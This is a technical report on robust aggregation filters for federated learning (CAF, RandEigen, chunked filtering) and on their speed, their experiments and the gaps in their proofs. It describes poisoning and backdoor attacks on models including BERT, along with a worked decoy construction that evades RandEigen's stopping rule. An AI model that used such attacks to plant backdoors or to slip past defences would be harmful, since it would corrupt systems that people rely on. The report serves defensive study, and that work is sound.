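Computing the Gram matrix for the MNIST network would take about half a second at the speed implied by the 150-second figure. It would also add at most about 1% to the multiplications needed for training, since each of the 100 clients makes five passes over 600 images per round, and each image requires at least three multiplications per parameter. However, the server has to do this extra work alone.

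Memory is not an obstacle at this size either. The Gram matrix for 100 vectors has only 10,000 entries. The inner product of two long vectors is the sum of the inner products of their chunks, so the server can load 1,000 coordinates at a time, compute a Gram matrix for each chunk, and add the matrices. It then runs a single filter on the sum. Chunking is harmless if the server makes only one decision about each vector.

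The basic idea predates the use of chunking, since the 2018 code for Sever already worked from the n-by-d matrix of gradients. With 100 clients, computing the Gram matrix would take only about 10 billion multiplications, even for the million-coordinate updates that Divide-and-Conquer samples.

The advantage disappears when there are many vectors. Zhu and colleagues tested the GAN aggregator with 1,000 clients and chunks of 100 coordinates. With these settings, computing a Gram matrix would take about ten times as many multiplications as building and decomposing the chunks' covariance matrices. With 10,000 vectors of 320,000 coordinates, computing the Gram matrix would take 32 trillion multiplications in every round, and finding all its eigenvectors would take about another trillion.

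The method is also harder to use when the vectors are spread over many machines. If each machine holds one slice of coordinates from all the vectors, it can compute its own table and send only n² numbers. If each machine holds complete vectors, the machines have to exchange large amounts of data first.

Rounding errors can also be a problem when the vectors are much longer than the differences between them, because the correction for the mean then subtracts large numbers that are almost equal. The server can reduce this error by first subtracting a common reference point, such as the coordinate-wise median, from every vector.

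### Power iteration

For larger numbers of vectors, power iteration can find the top eigenvector without building either matrix. It starts with a random direction v, multiplies it by the covariance matrix Σ, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each multiplication stretches v most along the direction of greatest variance, so the other components shrink relative to the component in that direction. If the second-largest eigenvalue is 90% of the largest, the second eigenvector's relative share shrinks by a tenth at each step and falls to about 1% of its starting value after 44 steps.

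The server can multiply by Σ without computing the matrix, because

Σv = (1/n) · [(v · (x₁ − m))(x₁ − m) + … + (v · (xₙ − m))(xₙ − m)],

where m is the mean of the vectors. It computes n inner products and then a weighted sum of the vectors, which takes about 2nd multiplications. With 100 vectors of 320,000 coordinates, that is 64 million per step, or 2.8 billion for 44 steps. This is slightly less than the Gram matrix needs, but the server has to run power iteration again after each removal. The Gram matrix is therefore cheaper from the second round on. With 10,000 vectors, 44 steps of power iteration take less than a hundredth of the multiplications needed for the Gram matrix.

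Power iteration is slow to settle on a single direction when the two largest eigenvalues are nearly equal. This matters little for filtering, because the result is then a mixture of directions whose variances are all close to the maximum. The n²d estimate cited by Choudhary and colleagues assumes the stricter requirement that the error shrink in proportion to 1/n, which can take on the order of n steps. The inputs in their reduction are not difficult for power iteration. In the covariance matrix from their proof, the second eigenvalue is about 1 − ε times the first if there are enough vectors. When ε = 0.1, this ratio is 90%, the same as in the example.

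### The near-linear-time algorithms of 2019

A filter that uses power iteration may still have to read all the data many times, because it can take up to 2εn rounds. Two algorithms from 2019 were designed to avoid this and run in time roughly proportional to nd. Yu Cheng, Ilias Diakonikolas and Rong Ge presented one in *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time*. Yihe Dong, Samuel Hopkins and Jerry Li presented the other, which uses quantum entropy scoring. Despite its name, this technique runs on ordinary computers. It scores vectors along many high-variance directions at once, so corrupted vectors in different directions do not each need a separate round.

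Choudhary and colleagues list both as strong aggregators with the best possible order of bias, but give reasons for not using them:

- **Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge.** The running time is of order nd/ε⁶. The algorithm has to solve a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem whose unknown is a matrix, and Choudhary and colleagues know of no solver fast enough in high dimensions.
- **Dong, Hopkins and Li.** The running time is of order nd times a power of log d. Choudhary and colleagues object that its analysis relies on extra information about the number of corrupted directions.

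The factor of 1/ε⁶ is a serious drawback in practice. At ε = 0.2 it is 15,625, so 100 vectors of 320,000 coordinates would need about 500 billion operations, even ignoring constant factors. That is more than one pass over the chunks takes, and about 150 times as many as computing the Gram matrix takes.

Zhu and colleagues omitted the details of both methods because their paper is mainly about statistical accuracy. These objections are practical and do not show that whole-vector filtering must be slow. If Choudhary and colleagues' description is right, the two algorithms are also evidence against a fundamental bottleneck, since both run in far less than d³ time. With only 100 vectors, however, they offer little benefit. A plain filter needs at most 40 rounds at ε = 0.2, and with the Gram matrix, every round after the first takes very little computation.

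### CAF: filtering without a threshold

Among these sources, Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025) were the first to train neural networks with an efficient whole-vector filter, in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*. Their aim was to protect clients' data from a curious server. Each client adds random noise to its update, and pairs of clients share part of that noise. The shared part cancels in the average, as in secure aggregation. The noise makes malicious updates harder to recognise. An ordinary filter also needs a bound on the variance of honest updates, which the server may not have or which may reveal private information to it.

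Their Covariance-bound Agnostic Filter (CAF) needs only f, an upper limit on the number of corrupted vectors. It works as follows:

1. Give every vector a weight of 1.
2. Compute the weighted mean, the top eigenvalue and the top eigenvector.
3. If this is the smallest top eigenvalue so far, save the mean.
4. Score the vectors along the top eigenvector and multiply each weight by 1 − τᵢ/τ_max.
5. If the weights still add up to at least n − 2f, return to step 2. Otherwise, return the saved mean.

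The filter has no stopping threshold, so it runs for longer than necessary and then returns the mean with the smallest top eigenvalue it found. As in ordinary filtering, the honest vectors lose no more weight than the corrupted ones while the corrupted ones account for at least half of the total score, so this phase can remove a total weight of at most 2f. The top eigenvalue must therefore fall to a level that the honest vectors largely explain before the total weight drops below n − 2f. The returned mean has a top eigenvalue at least that small.

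CAF has no fixed threshold for HIDRA to exploit. In the running example, ten corrupted vectors at a distance of 9.5 just pass a filter with a threshold of 9. CAF would still score them, and its first round would remove all ten because each scores about 73, while an honest vector scores about 1.9 on average. However, CAF also keeps filtering when there is no attack, and the mean it saves may leave out some honest vectors.

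Allouah and colleagues prove a bound that includes this loss. For every set S of n − f input vectors, including any that contains only honest ones,

‖output − mean of S‖² ≤ κ · ‖Σ_S‖₂, with κ = 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)².

Here ‖Σ_S‖₂ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the vectors in S. If there are 100 vectors and the honest ones have a standard deviation of at most 1 in every direction, the error is at most 0.92 when f = 10, 1.63 when f = 20 and 6 when f = 40. The ordinary filter with a threshold of 9 had a limit of 1 at f = 10, but that limit required knowing the honest variance and didn't account for the honest vectors the filter removed.

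The bound holds whenever fewer than half the vectors are corrupted, with no assumption about the distribution or number of honest vectors. SMEA, an earlier aggregator by some of the same researchers, has a similar guarantee, but its running time grows exponentially with f because it searches all groups of n − f vectors for the one whose covariance has the smallest top eigenvalue. With 100 vectors and f = 10, there are about 17 trillion such groups.

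Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, use CAF's guarantee to bound the error of a whole training run. They treat the aggregated gradient as a true gradient with a limited error, so they can apply existing results about inexact gradients. The final error depends on how much the honest clients' gradients differ along a single direction at the best parameters, and does not grow with the number of parameters. This result assumes convex losses, so it does not directly cover neural networks.

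### What CAF costs and how it performed

If CAF builds the full covariance matrix, it takes on the order of f(nd² + d³) operations. Allouah and colleagues used power iteration instead, which reduces this to f·n·d·log d. They state that this version keeps the guarantee up to constants, and they used it in all their experiments. For the network they trained, with 431,080 parameters, 100 clients and f = 10, the formulas give about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations for the full matrix and 6 × 10⁹ for power iteration. An exact version based on the Gram matrix would need about 4 × 10⁹.

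Lee and colleagues, who published RandEigen in the same year, state that all earlier strong aggregators they know of take at least on the order of nd² operations. CAF with power iteration takes fewer in high dimensions, as do the algorithms from 2019. But CAF's running time grows faster than the size of the data as the number of clients grows. If the corrupted fraction stays the same, f grows with n, so doubling the number of clients roughly quadruples the filter's running time.

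The main experiments used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and added noise for differential privacy, a formal limit on how much the results can reveal about any one person or client. In one test, 100 clients trained a network for 30 steps, and the malicious clients sent updates designed to stay close to the spread of the honest ones. With five malicious clients, CAF and the shared noise reached 83% accuracy on MNIST and 72% on Fashion-MNIST. Plain averaging reached the same accuracy with no attackers and a fully trusted server. With ten malicious clients, accuracy was slightly lower. If the five malicious clients also passed their shared noise to the server, the honest clients had to add more noise of their own, and accuracy on MNIST fell by 8%.

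Another test compared CAF with five older aggregators: the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median, MultiKrum and a variant that averages the values closest to the median. It used ten honest clients with differing data and up to five malicious ones. When the malicious clients trained on wrong labels, CAF reached about 90% accuracy on both datasets, almost the same as training without an attack. The median, trimmed mean and geometric median reached just above 50% at best. When the malicious clients reversed the signs of their updates, CAF reached nearly 80%, again the best result. MultiKrum matched CAF on Fashion-MNIST with wrong labels but did much worse in the other cases.

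The strong bound explains only part of this lead. Ten honest vectors can vary in at most nine directions, so their total variance is at most nine times their top eigenvalue. Leaving out constants, this makes the strong bound on the error at most three times tighter than a bound based on total variance, however many parameters the network has. CAF's bound is also loose with five malicious clients out of 15, allowing an error of about 3.5 honest standard deviations. The privacy noise probably helped CAF, because noise that varies independently in each coordinate brings the ratio of total variance to top eigenvalue close to its maximum.

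These experiments show that whole-vector filtering is practical for a network slightly larger than the one for which Zhu and colleagues used chunks. They are weaker evidence that it is secure, because the four attacks Allouah and colleagues used did not include HIDRA or any other attack designed against a filter.

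## What does RandEigen change, and what is proved about it?

RandEigen filters whole vectors and has no fixed threshold, so it avoids both weaknesses that HIDRA exploits. Lee and colleagues presented it at CCS, a computer security conference, in October 2025. In their tests, it ran about 15 times faster than chunked filtering and kept models accurate under HIDRA. The theoretical support for RandEigen is much weaker than this experimental evidence. For small networks, its error bound is worse than that of the coordinate-wise median, and a simple example contradicts the main theorem.

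### The algorithm

RandEigen needs only the n vectors and the assumed corrupted fraction ε. For vectors with d coordinates, it works as follows:

1. Compress each vector to k = log(d)/0.1² coordinates by multiplying it by a random d-by-k matrix.
2. Estimate the top eigenvalue and top eigenvector of the compressed vectors by power iteration.
3. If the top eigenvalue differs from the previous round's by at most one part in 100,000, stop.
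4. Score each compressed vector by its distance from the mean along the top eigenvector, without squaring it.
5. If no more than (1 − 5ε)n vectors remain, stop.
6. Remove each vector with a probability equal to its score divided by the highest score, then return to step 2.

The loop also ends after 2εn rounds. RandEigen then averages the remaining vectors at their original length. It uses the compressed copies only to choose which vectors to keep.

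Step 1 is a Johnson–Lindenstrauss projection. Each entry of the random matrix comes from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/k, so each of the k compressed coordinates is a random weighted sum of all the original ones. The square of each compressed coordinate is, on average, 1/k of the original vector's squared length. The sum of the k squares therefore equals that squared length on average, and most of the random errors cancel.

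The image networks in the tests have about 260,000 parameters, for which k is about 1,250. This gives a typical error of about 4% in a squared length, or 2% in a length. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, on the order of (log n)/e² compressed coordinates are enough to preserve the distances between all pairs of n vectors to within a fraction e, with high probability. That number does not depend on how many coordinates the vectors had originally.

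The new stopping rule in step 3 replaces the threshold. Lee and colleagues reason that the top eigenvalue falls as the filter removes harmful vectors, then levels off once only harmless ones are left. The server therefore does not need to know the variance of honest updates in advance, and an attacker has no published threshold to target.

### Speed

With 100 clients and the small image networks, RandEigen took 2.1 to 2.8 seconds per aggregation. Filtering in chunks of 1,000 coordinates took 32 to 42 seconds. The gap grows quickly with chunk length, and at about 9,000 coordinates, filtering in chunks took more than 300 times as long as RandEigen.

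An exact whole-vector filter would need even less arithmetic. Projecting 100 vectors from 260,000 to 1,250 coordinates takes about 33 billion multiplications, while computing their Gram matrix takes about 2.6 billion. The ratio is k/n, where k is the number of compressed coordinates and n is the number of vectors, so the projection saves work only when n is larger than k. In the tests with BERT, a language model, k is about 1,870 and there were only 20 clients, so the projection takes about 90 times as many multiplications as the Gram matrix. Lee and colleagues call their running time quasi-linear because k grows only with the logarithm of d, but the formula for k also divides that logarithm by 0.1², which multiplies it by 100.

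RandEigen's speed advantage is well supported only for the small networks, because the published times for BERT are hard to interpret. Three of the BERT times for the older methods match the MNIST times to the hundredth of a second, although BERT has about 500 times as many parameters, so they are probably copying errors. RandEigen's own time for BERT, about 1.7 seconds, is shorter than its times for the small networks, although the projection should take about 150 times as many multiplications.

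### The tests

Lee and colleagues built on code from Zhu and colleagues and from Choudhary and colleagues, and used similar image networks. They trained these networks for 100 steps with 100 clients and fine-tuned BERT for 20 steps with 20 clients. The table shows accuracy in percent. In the rows with HIDRA, 20% of the clients were malicious.

| Test | RandEigen | Chunked filtering | Plain averaging |
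|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no attack | 94.5 | 93.0 | 94.5 |
| MNIST, HIDRA | 93.4 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, no attack | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, HIDRA | 76.8 | 10.1 | 8.8 |
| BERT, no attack | 92.5 | 92.9 | 94.5 |
| BERT, HIDRA | 92.7 | 43.7 | 44.8 |

Without an attack, RandEigen lost no accuracy on the image tasks and just under two points on BERT. Under the HIDRA attack, it lost about one point on MNIST and four on Fashion-MNIST.

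RandEigen and chunked filtering performed about equally well against older attacks. Under the trimmed-mean attack, both kept accuracy on MNIST at 94.1%, while accuracy fell to 14.7% with plain averaging. Two backdoor attacks on the image networks succeeded 3% to 14% of the time with either filter, compared with 20% to 35% with plain averaging. RandEigen did better against the model poisoning attack, which succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 30% for chunked filtering. A backdoor attack that alters BERT's internal representation of a trigger word succeeded 6.6% of the time with RandEigen, 9.1% with chunked filtering and 100% with plain averaging.

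Lee and colleagues also tried larger shares of malicious clients. Results were similar up to 33%. Beyond that, either accuracy dropped sharply or attacks succeeded as often as without a defence.

Two further tests covered centralized training on MNIST. In gradient matching, the attacker alters training images so that their gradients push the model towards a chosen mistake. In a subpopulation attack, the poisoned examples target one subgroup of the data. Both attacks work with less than 5% of the data poisoned. RandEigen reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 87% to 4.2% and that of the subpopulation attack from 93% to 3.1%, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The poisoned gradients were clear outliers in the first training step, so these attacks were relatively easy to filter out.

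The last test adapted an attack that normally edits a finished model's parameters to plant a backdoor. Malicious clients applied the edit in every round and sent the resulting gradients. When 10% to 20% of clients were malicious, the backdoor worked about 94% of the time with plain averaging and at most 2.5% of the time with RandEigen.

### How many honest vectors it removes

RandEigen can remove many honest vectors because it keeps filtering after the corrupted ones are gone. In the running example, ten of the 100 vectors are corrupted and the honest ones have variance 1. If the corrupted vectors lie at distance 9.5, the first round removes all ten, along with about 12 honest ones. Once only honest Gaussian vectors are left, the average score is about 30% of the highest, so each further round removes about 30% of the remaining vectors.

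The eigenvalue stopping rule would rarely end the loop this quickly, because every round removes at least one vector, and removing one in 100 typically changes the variance by far more than one part in 100,000. The rule in step 5 would usually end the loop instead, which in the example happens once 50 or fewer vectors remain. The algorithm checks the number of vectors before each removal, so the last round can leave well under 50, and the filter would end with roughly 40 of the original 90 honest vectors.

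The main tests use ε = 0.2, which makes (1 − 5ε)n zero, so step 5 gives no protection. If the eigenvalue never settled, the published procedure would reduce 80 honest vectors to fewer than 15 in about five rounds. Lee and colleagues report accuracy but not how many vectors the filter kept. The high accuracy suggests that either the filter stopped early or the average of a few honest updates was good enough.

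Dong, Hopkins and Li had already analysed random removal in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019). Their theorem limits, with high probability, how many more honest vectors than corrupted ones are removed, provided the honest vectors hold less than half of the total score. An ordinary filter enforces a condition like this by stopping at a threshold, but RandEigen does not check for it.

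Researchers who later used RandEigen for a different purpose also found that it removed many honest clients. In *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning*, 30 clients fine-tuned language models with up to 410 million parameters. Some trained on text that carried a hidden statistical watermark, and the server used RandEigen to filter out their updates. With two such clients, it removed 96.5% of their updates, but about half of the clients it removed had not trained on watermarked text. That share was similar with five and nine watermarking clients.

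When the ordinary clients also trained on generated text and the watermark did not distort the text, the filter could not tell the watermarking clients' updates from the others. It still removed about 40% of the watermarking clients' updates, and 93% of the clients it removed were ordinary, which is close to the result of removing 40% of all clients at random. Filtering did little harm to the models, raising the loss by at most 0.34%, but all the ordinary clients held similar data, so removing some of them lost little information.

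### Why the error limit is so large

The main theorem covers an exact version of the algorithm, which works on full-length vectors and computes their eigenvectors exactly but keeps the new stopping rules. If ε is at most 1/12, the theorem states that the expected bias is at most β·√‖Σ‖₂, where

β = √20 · (2/ε + 2).

This factor does not depend on d, so the bound meets the definition of strong. But it grows as the corrupted fraction ε shrinks, while the best possible bias shrinks in proportion to √ε. The appendix states that the bias is of order √ε, but the formula does not support this.

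The table compares the factor with the best possible order and with the weak bound of √(εd), setting the constants in both to 1. The last column gives the number of coordinates above which RandEigen's limit is smaller than the weak bound.

| ε | RandEigen's factor | Best possible order, √ε | Coordinates needed to beat √(εd) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 903 | 0.10 | 82 million |
| 0.05 | 188 | 0.22 | 710,000 |
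| 1/12 | 116 | 0.29 | 160,000 |

For the small image networks with 5% malicious clients, the weak bound is about 115, well below RandEigen's strong bound of 188. For BERT, the weak bound is about 2,600, so the strong bound is 14 times tighter.

Part of the problem is the assumed stability constant δ, which limits how far the honest mean can move when an attacker deletes some of the honest vectors. Lee and colleagues set δ to √20, or about 4.5, standard deviations of the honest vectors, whatever the value of ε. But deleting a fraction 5ε of the vectors can move their mean by at most √(5ε/(1−5ε)) standard deviations, which is only 0.58 at ε = 0.05. Every finite set of honest vectors therefore satisfies the assumption.

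Using 0.58 in place of √20 would reduce the factor from 188 to about 24, and the strong bound would then be tighter than the weak one from about 12,000 coordinates upward. The factor would still grow in proportion to 1/√ε as ε shrinks.

The remaining growth comes from the unsquared scores. Along any direction, the vectors above the mean have the same total distance from it as the vectors below. If honest vectors lie on both sides, they can account for most of the total score even when the corrupted ones have moved the mean. The proof therefore guarantees progress only once the mean has moved past all but a few extreme honest vectors, which takes a shift of about 2δ/ε. An ordinary filter uses squared scores, so a group's contribution grows with the square of its distance, and the filter can guarantee progress after a much smaller shift.

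The theorem also limits ε to 1/12, so with 100 clients it covers at most eight malicious ones, while the main tests had 20. It bounds only the expected bias, averaged over the random removals, so the bias in a single step can exceed the bound.

### A gap in the main proof

An attacker can make the top eigenvalue stay the same between two rounds while harmful vectors remain. Suppose 95 of 100 vectors are honest, with mean zero and variance at most 1 in every direction. The other five are corrupted:

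- Two lie on opposite sides of the mean at distance 1,000,000.
- Two lie on opposite sides in a perpendicular direction, at distance 989,949.
- One lies at distance 100,000 in a third direction, perpendicular to both.

In the first round, the top eigenvector points along the most distant pair, and the top eigenvalue is 2 × 1,000,000²/100, or 20 billion. The exact filter removes this pair and almost certainly keeps all the other vectors, because their scores in this direction are close to zero.

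In the second round, the top eigenvector points along the other pair. There are now 98 vectors, so the top eigenvalue is 2 × 989,949²/98, which is again 20 billion. The eigenvalue therefore counts as settled, and the filter stops. The second pair cancels out in the average, but the fifth corrupted vector moves the average by 100,000/98, or about 1,020, which exceeds the theorem's limit of 188. The attacker can make the error arbitrarily large by moving all five vectors proportionally farther away.

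Near its end, the proof shows that the mean has moved little along the top eigenvector, then wrongly concludes that it has moved little in every direction. Decoys make this inference fail by creating the largest variance in a direction where the mean has not moved. A filter with a threshold would not stop in this example, because 20 billion is far above any reasonable threshold. CAF, the threshold-free filter of Allouah and colleagues, also avoids the problem, because it does not stop when the eigenvalue settles.

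The example contradicts the theorem for the exact version, but it would rarely work against RandEigen itself. The random projection changes the variance along each pair by about 4%, in a way the attacker can't predict. The two eigenvalues would then be within one part in 100,000 of each other less than once in several thousand steps. The 40 or so steps of power iteration also would not reliably separate two directions whose variances differ by only 2%.

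Randomness therefore gives RandEigen some practical protection that the exact version lacks, but it does not fix the proof, because RandEigen's theorem starts from the exact version's error limit.

### What the projection can hide

The step from the exact version to the compressed one also has problems. To show that the compressed vectors have the right top eigenvector, Lee and colleagues compare two averages over all possible random matrices. Both averages are zero because the random entries are as likely to be negative as positive. The equation would therefore hold with any number in place of the eigenvalue, so it shows nothing about the top eigenvector.

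According to another result, the probabilities that the exact and compressed versions remove a given vector differ by at most 1/9, except with a probability of at most 8/d^0.225. That limit is 48% for the small image networks and 12% for BERT. The result covers only one vector at a time. Adding up the limits for all the vectors gives more than 100% in both cases, so the result cannot show that all the scores are accurate at once.

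The proof of this result also accounts for only each vector's component along the top eigenvector, but the projection mixes in all the other components, which act as noise. Suppose the honest vectors vary independently in 260,000 coordinates, with variance 1 in each, and there are enough vectors for the top eigenvalue to be close to 1. Each compressed coordinate is a weighted sum of all 260,000 original coordinates, with squared weights of about 1/1,250, so its variance is about 210.

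The honest standard deviation in every compressed direction is therefore about 14.5, but the distance between the honest and corrupted groups stays about the same. Corrupted vectors 10 standard deviations from the honest mean are easy to detect before compression, but afterward they are less than one standard deviation away. This loss of separation grows with √(d/k), which is about 720 for a billion parameters, so the compressed filter cannot guarantee a bias that is independent of d.

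Divide-and-Conquer's sampling of coordinates causes the same kind of loss. With a million parameters, sampling weakens an evenly spread shift tenfold relative to the honest spread, while RandEigen's projection weakens it about 27-fold. However, sampling can miss a shift confined to a few coordinates, and an attacker cannot hide a shift from the projection this way.

With 100 vectors, the projection causes little distortion. Their top eigenvalue before projection is already about 2,700, because 260,000 units of variance are spread over at most 99 directions. By a standard estimate from random matrix theory, compression multiplies the top eigenvalue by at most about (1 + √(n/k))², or 1.6 in this case. For 10,000 vectors, the top eigenvalue would rise roughly tenfold. The projection is thus accurate when there are few vectors, but the exact Gram matrix then takes less computation. With many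 vectors, the projection would save computation but is too coarse.

Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning*, analyse a projection that preserves lengths in every direction the vectors span. They use it to speed up rules based on distances, such as Krum and the geometric median. The server computes each client's weight from the compressed updates and applies it to the originals, as RandEigen does with its removals. For a relative error e in squared length and a probability of failure p, their theorem requires

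k ≥ (18/e²) · (n + 2·log(2/p)).

The required number of compressed coordinates grows with the number of vectors, n. For 100 vectors, an error of 10% and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 193,000, compared with RandEigen's 1,250. Compression to that size would save little on the small image networks, which have only 260,000 parameters. Accepting an error of 50% reduces the requirement to about 7,700. The formula's constants are conservative, and the estimate of 1.6 suggests that 1,250 coordinates are enough for 100 vectors. But the formula confirms that a number based only on log d can't be enough for every n.

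### HIDRA and attacks designed for RandEigen

The tests show that RandEigen resists HIDRA as published, but not that it resists an attacker who has studied RandEigen. Lee and colleagues' threat model allows such an attacker, who knows everything except the server's random numbers. They describe HIDRA as adaptive, but Choudhary and colleagues adapted it to chunked filters with fixed thresholds. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the version they tested "overfits to sharp thresholds", which is why RandEigen stops it.

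An attack designed for RandEigen could use two of the weaknesses described above. It could target the eigenvalue test with decoys, and if the server has thousands of vectors, it could hide in the noise that compression adds. As of December 2026, no attack designed for RandEigen appears to have been published, so its resistance to one is untested.

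## Do the conditions of the theorems hold in neural network training?

The conditions hold only in part. A strong aggregator's guarantee is useful only if the top eigenvalue of the honest vectors' covariance matrix is small. In training, there are usually far more parameters than vectors, clients often hold different data, and the server has to guess how many clients are malicious. Measurements on small networks suggest that the top eigenvalue grows little with the number of parameters, d. But they imply that strong aggregators' advantage over weak ones is much smaller than the theoretical factor of √d.

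### More parameters than vectors

Suppose the d coordinates of n honest vectors vary independently, each with variance 1. With a very large number of vectors, the top eigenvalue would be close to 1. With few vectors, chance patterns raise it to about

(1 + √(d/n))²,

a standard result of random matrix theory. For 100 vectors with 320,000 coordinates, the size of the MNIST network in the chunking tests, the top eigenvalue is about 3,300 and its square root is about 58.

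The following comparisons are derived from this formula, not taken from published results, and they leave out constants. If a tenth of the vectors are corrupted, the strong bound is √0.1 × 58, or about 18. With a top eigenvalue of 1, it would be 0.32. A bound based on the total variance, such as the one for the trimmed mean, is √(0.1 × 320,000), or about 179. The strong bound is therefore tighter by a factor of about 10, which is √n, rather than the factor of √d, or 566, that a top eigenvalue of 1 would give.

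Other kinds of noise cannot raise this advantage much, because n vectors vary in at most n − 1 directions. The strong bound can therefore be at most √(n − 1) times tighter, however many parameters the network has. For the 20 clients in the BERT tests, that is a factor of about 4.

The advantage over chunking shrinks too. In a chunk of 1,000 coordinates, 100 honest vectors have a top eigenvalue of about 17, whose square root is about 4.2. Over 320 chunks, the errors combine to 4.2 × √320, or about 74, compared with 58 for whole-vector filtering. If the server sets every threshold to the same multiple of the honest top eigenvalue, chunking makes the worst-case error only 1.3 times as large. HIDRA would lose about a quarter of its effect if an attacker adjusted it to the whole-vector threshold. RandEigen's success against HIDRA does not contradict this, because the tests used the version of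 the attack designed for chunks.

An error of 18 is smaller than ordinary sampling noise. Even without an attack, the mean of 100 such vectors lies about √(d/n), or 57, from the true gradient. The strong bound limits the attacker's contribution to about a third of this noise, while the weak bound allows about three times the noise. However, an attacker can push in the same direction at every step, while the direction of sampling noise varies.

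The error bound that Allouah and colleagues proved for training with CAF, their filter without a threshold, also depends on d/n. Their clients add privacy noise with equal variance in every coordinate, and the bound multiplies part of this noise by 1 + d/(n − f), where f is the number of malicious clients. With 431,080 parameters and 90 honest clients, that factor is about 4,800. Allouah and colleagues also calculate that using the trimmed mean instead of CAF would make the main privacy term n times larger. This term measures squared error, so the error as a distance would again be √n times larger.

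### How many directions do gradients vary in?

Real gradients vary much more in some directions than in others. The effective rank r measures this as the total variance divided by the top eigenvalue of the covariance. It is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction and d if it is equal in every direction. Up to constants, r can replace d in the formula, so the top eigenvalue of the covariance of n honest vectors is about (1 + √(r/n))² times its value with unlimited vectors.

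Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, measured how fast the eigenvalues fall. They held a network's parameters fixed, computed gradients on thousands of random batches, and found the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix. In most cases the eigenvalues followed a power law, with the k-th largest approximately equal to

λₖ = λ₁ · k⁻ˢ.

A larger exponent s means the variance is concentrated in fewer directions. The table shows the measured exponents for LeNet (a small convolutional network) and a fully connected network.

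| Network and data | s before training | s after training |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.43 | 1.30 |
| LeNet, CIFAR10 | 1.30 | 1.26 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.86 | 0.87 |

Under a power law with exponent s, the effective rank in d dimensions is the sum 1 + 2⁻ˢ + 3⁻ˢ + … + d⁻ˢ. For LeNet it is between 3 and 4.5, although the CIFAR10 version has 62,006 parameters. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) notes that the effective dimension stays bounded as d grows if the exponent is above 1. For exponents below 1, the sum keeps growing, but slowly. With the fully connected network's exponent, it would be about 28 for 100,000 parameters and 115 for a billion.

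These sums assume that the power law continues through all the eigenvalues. The cut-off that Xie and colleagues used for their statistical test corresponds to a sample of about 1,000, so the fit probably covers only the largest thousand. But the rest cannot be larger than the thousandth, so LeNet's effective rank is at most about 14 even if the eigenvalues stop falling there. A few of the largest eigenvalues also lay above the power law, usually nine for datasets with ten classes, and the ninth could be ten times as large as the tenth. If the nine were about equal and held most of the variance, the effective rank would be about nine.

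An effective rank of r = 4 mostly solves the problem of having too few vectors. With 100 vectors, the honest top eigenvalue is only about 1.4 times the value it would have with unlimited vectors. The number of vectors needed for stability falls from order d/ε to about r/ε, which is 40 when ε = 0.1. For gradients like these, the strong bound is almost independent of the number of parameters.

A low effective rank also makes weak aggregators better, because their error depends on the total variance. The strong bound is then tighter by a factor of only √r, or 2 when r = 4, so constants can determine which guarantee is tighter. Gaucher and colleagues analyse a weak rule that is a version of the Huber estimator. It starts from a guess, computes each vector's difference from it, shortens the largest differences to a common length, moves the guess by roughly the average difference, and repeats.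 Its squared error is at most 2f/(n − 3f) times the total variance. For 100 vectors with f = 10, this coefficient is 0.29, while CAF's bound is 0.84 times the top eigenvalue. CAF therefore has the tighter guarantee only if the effective rank is above about 3, and the values for LeNet are close to that threshold.

The formula for the top eigenvalue also assumes that extreme values are rare. *Stochastic Optimization Under Power-Law Spectra* (2026) points out that the eigenvalues follow a different law if individual entries have tails so heavy that their variance is infinite. A few extreme entries then determine the largest eigenvalues. Xie and colleagues found little sign of such heavy tails in LeNet. When they followed individual parameters' gradients over many batches of 100 examples, the gradients almost never fitted a power law, and 57% to 67% were consistent with a Gaussian. Heavy tails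 did appear across the parameters within a single gradient, but unequal variances are enough to explain them.

There is less evidence on large language models. Xie and colleagues did not test large transformers, and they found that Adam, an optimiser widely used for such models, breaks the power law. Adam divides each coordinate by the typical size of its recent gradients, which evens out the variances. If clients sent updates scaled this way, the effective rank would probably be higher. In *Spectral Lens*, Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026) studied language models with up to 3.57 billion parameters. They computed a separate gradient for each text sequence, but they analysed one weight matrix at a time, and the concentration varied between matrices. *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026) tracks a similar measure during the fine-tuning of speech language models, but it uses five gradients at a time,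 so the result cannot exceed five. Neither study provides an effective rank for the whole gradient of a large model.

### Clients with different data

Larger batches reduce the spread that comes from random sampling. They do not reduce the spread between clients that hold different data, such as phones whose owners write in different languages. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, use a standard measure of this spread. Let H be the set of honest clients, ∇Lᵢ(w) the gradient on all of client i's data, and ∇L_H(w) the average of these gradients over H. The heterogeneity bound G² is a number such that, for every w,

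(1/|H|) · Σ ‖∇Lᵢ(w) − ∇L_H(w)‖² ≤ G²,

where the sum runs over the honest clients.

If this is all that the server can assume, no algorithm can guarantee a final gradient whose squared length is below the order of (f/n) · G², however long it trains and whichever aggregator it uses. A malicious client can behave exactly like an honest client with unusual data, so any rule that ignores the malicious client must sometimes ignore the honest one too.

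A more general version of the bound lets the differences grow with the gradient, replacing G² with G² + B²‖∇L_H(w)‖². Under this bound, no algorithm can give a useful guarantee if the malicious share exceeds 1/(2 + B²). With B² = 2, the limit falls from a half to a quarter. For convex problems, Gaucher and colleagues cite a worst-case value of B² = 2(L/μ − 1), where L and μ are the largest and smallest curvatures of the loss. If L/μ is 10, then B² = 18 and the limit is 5%.

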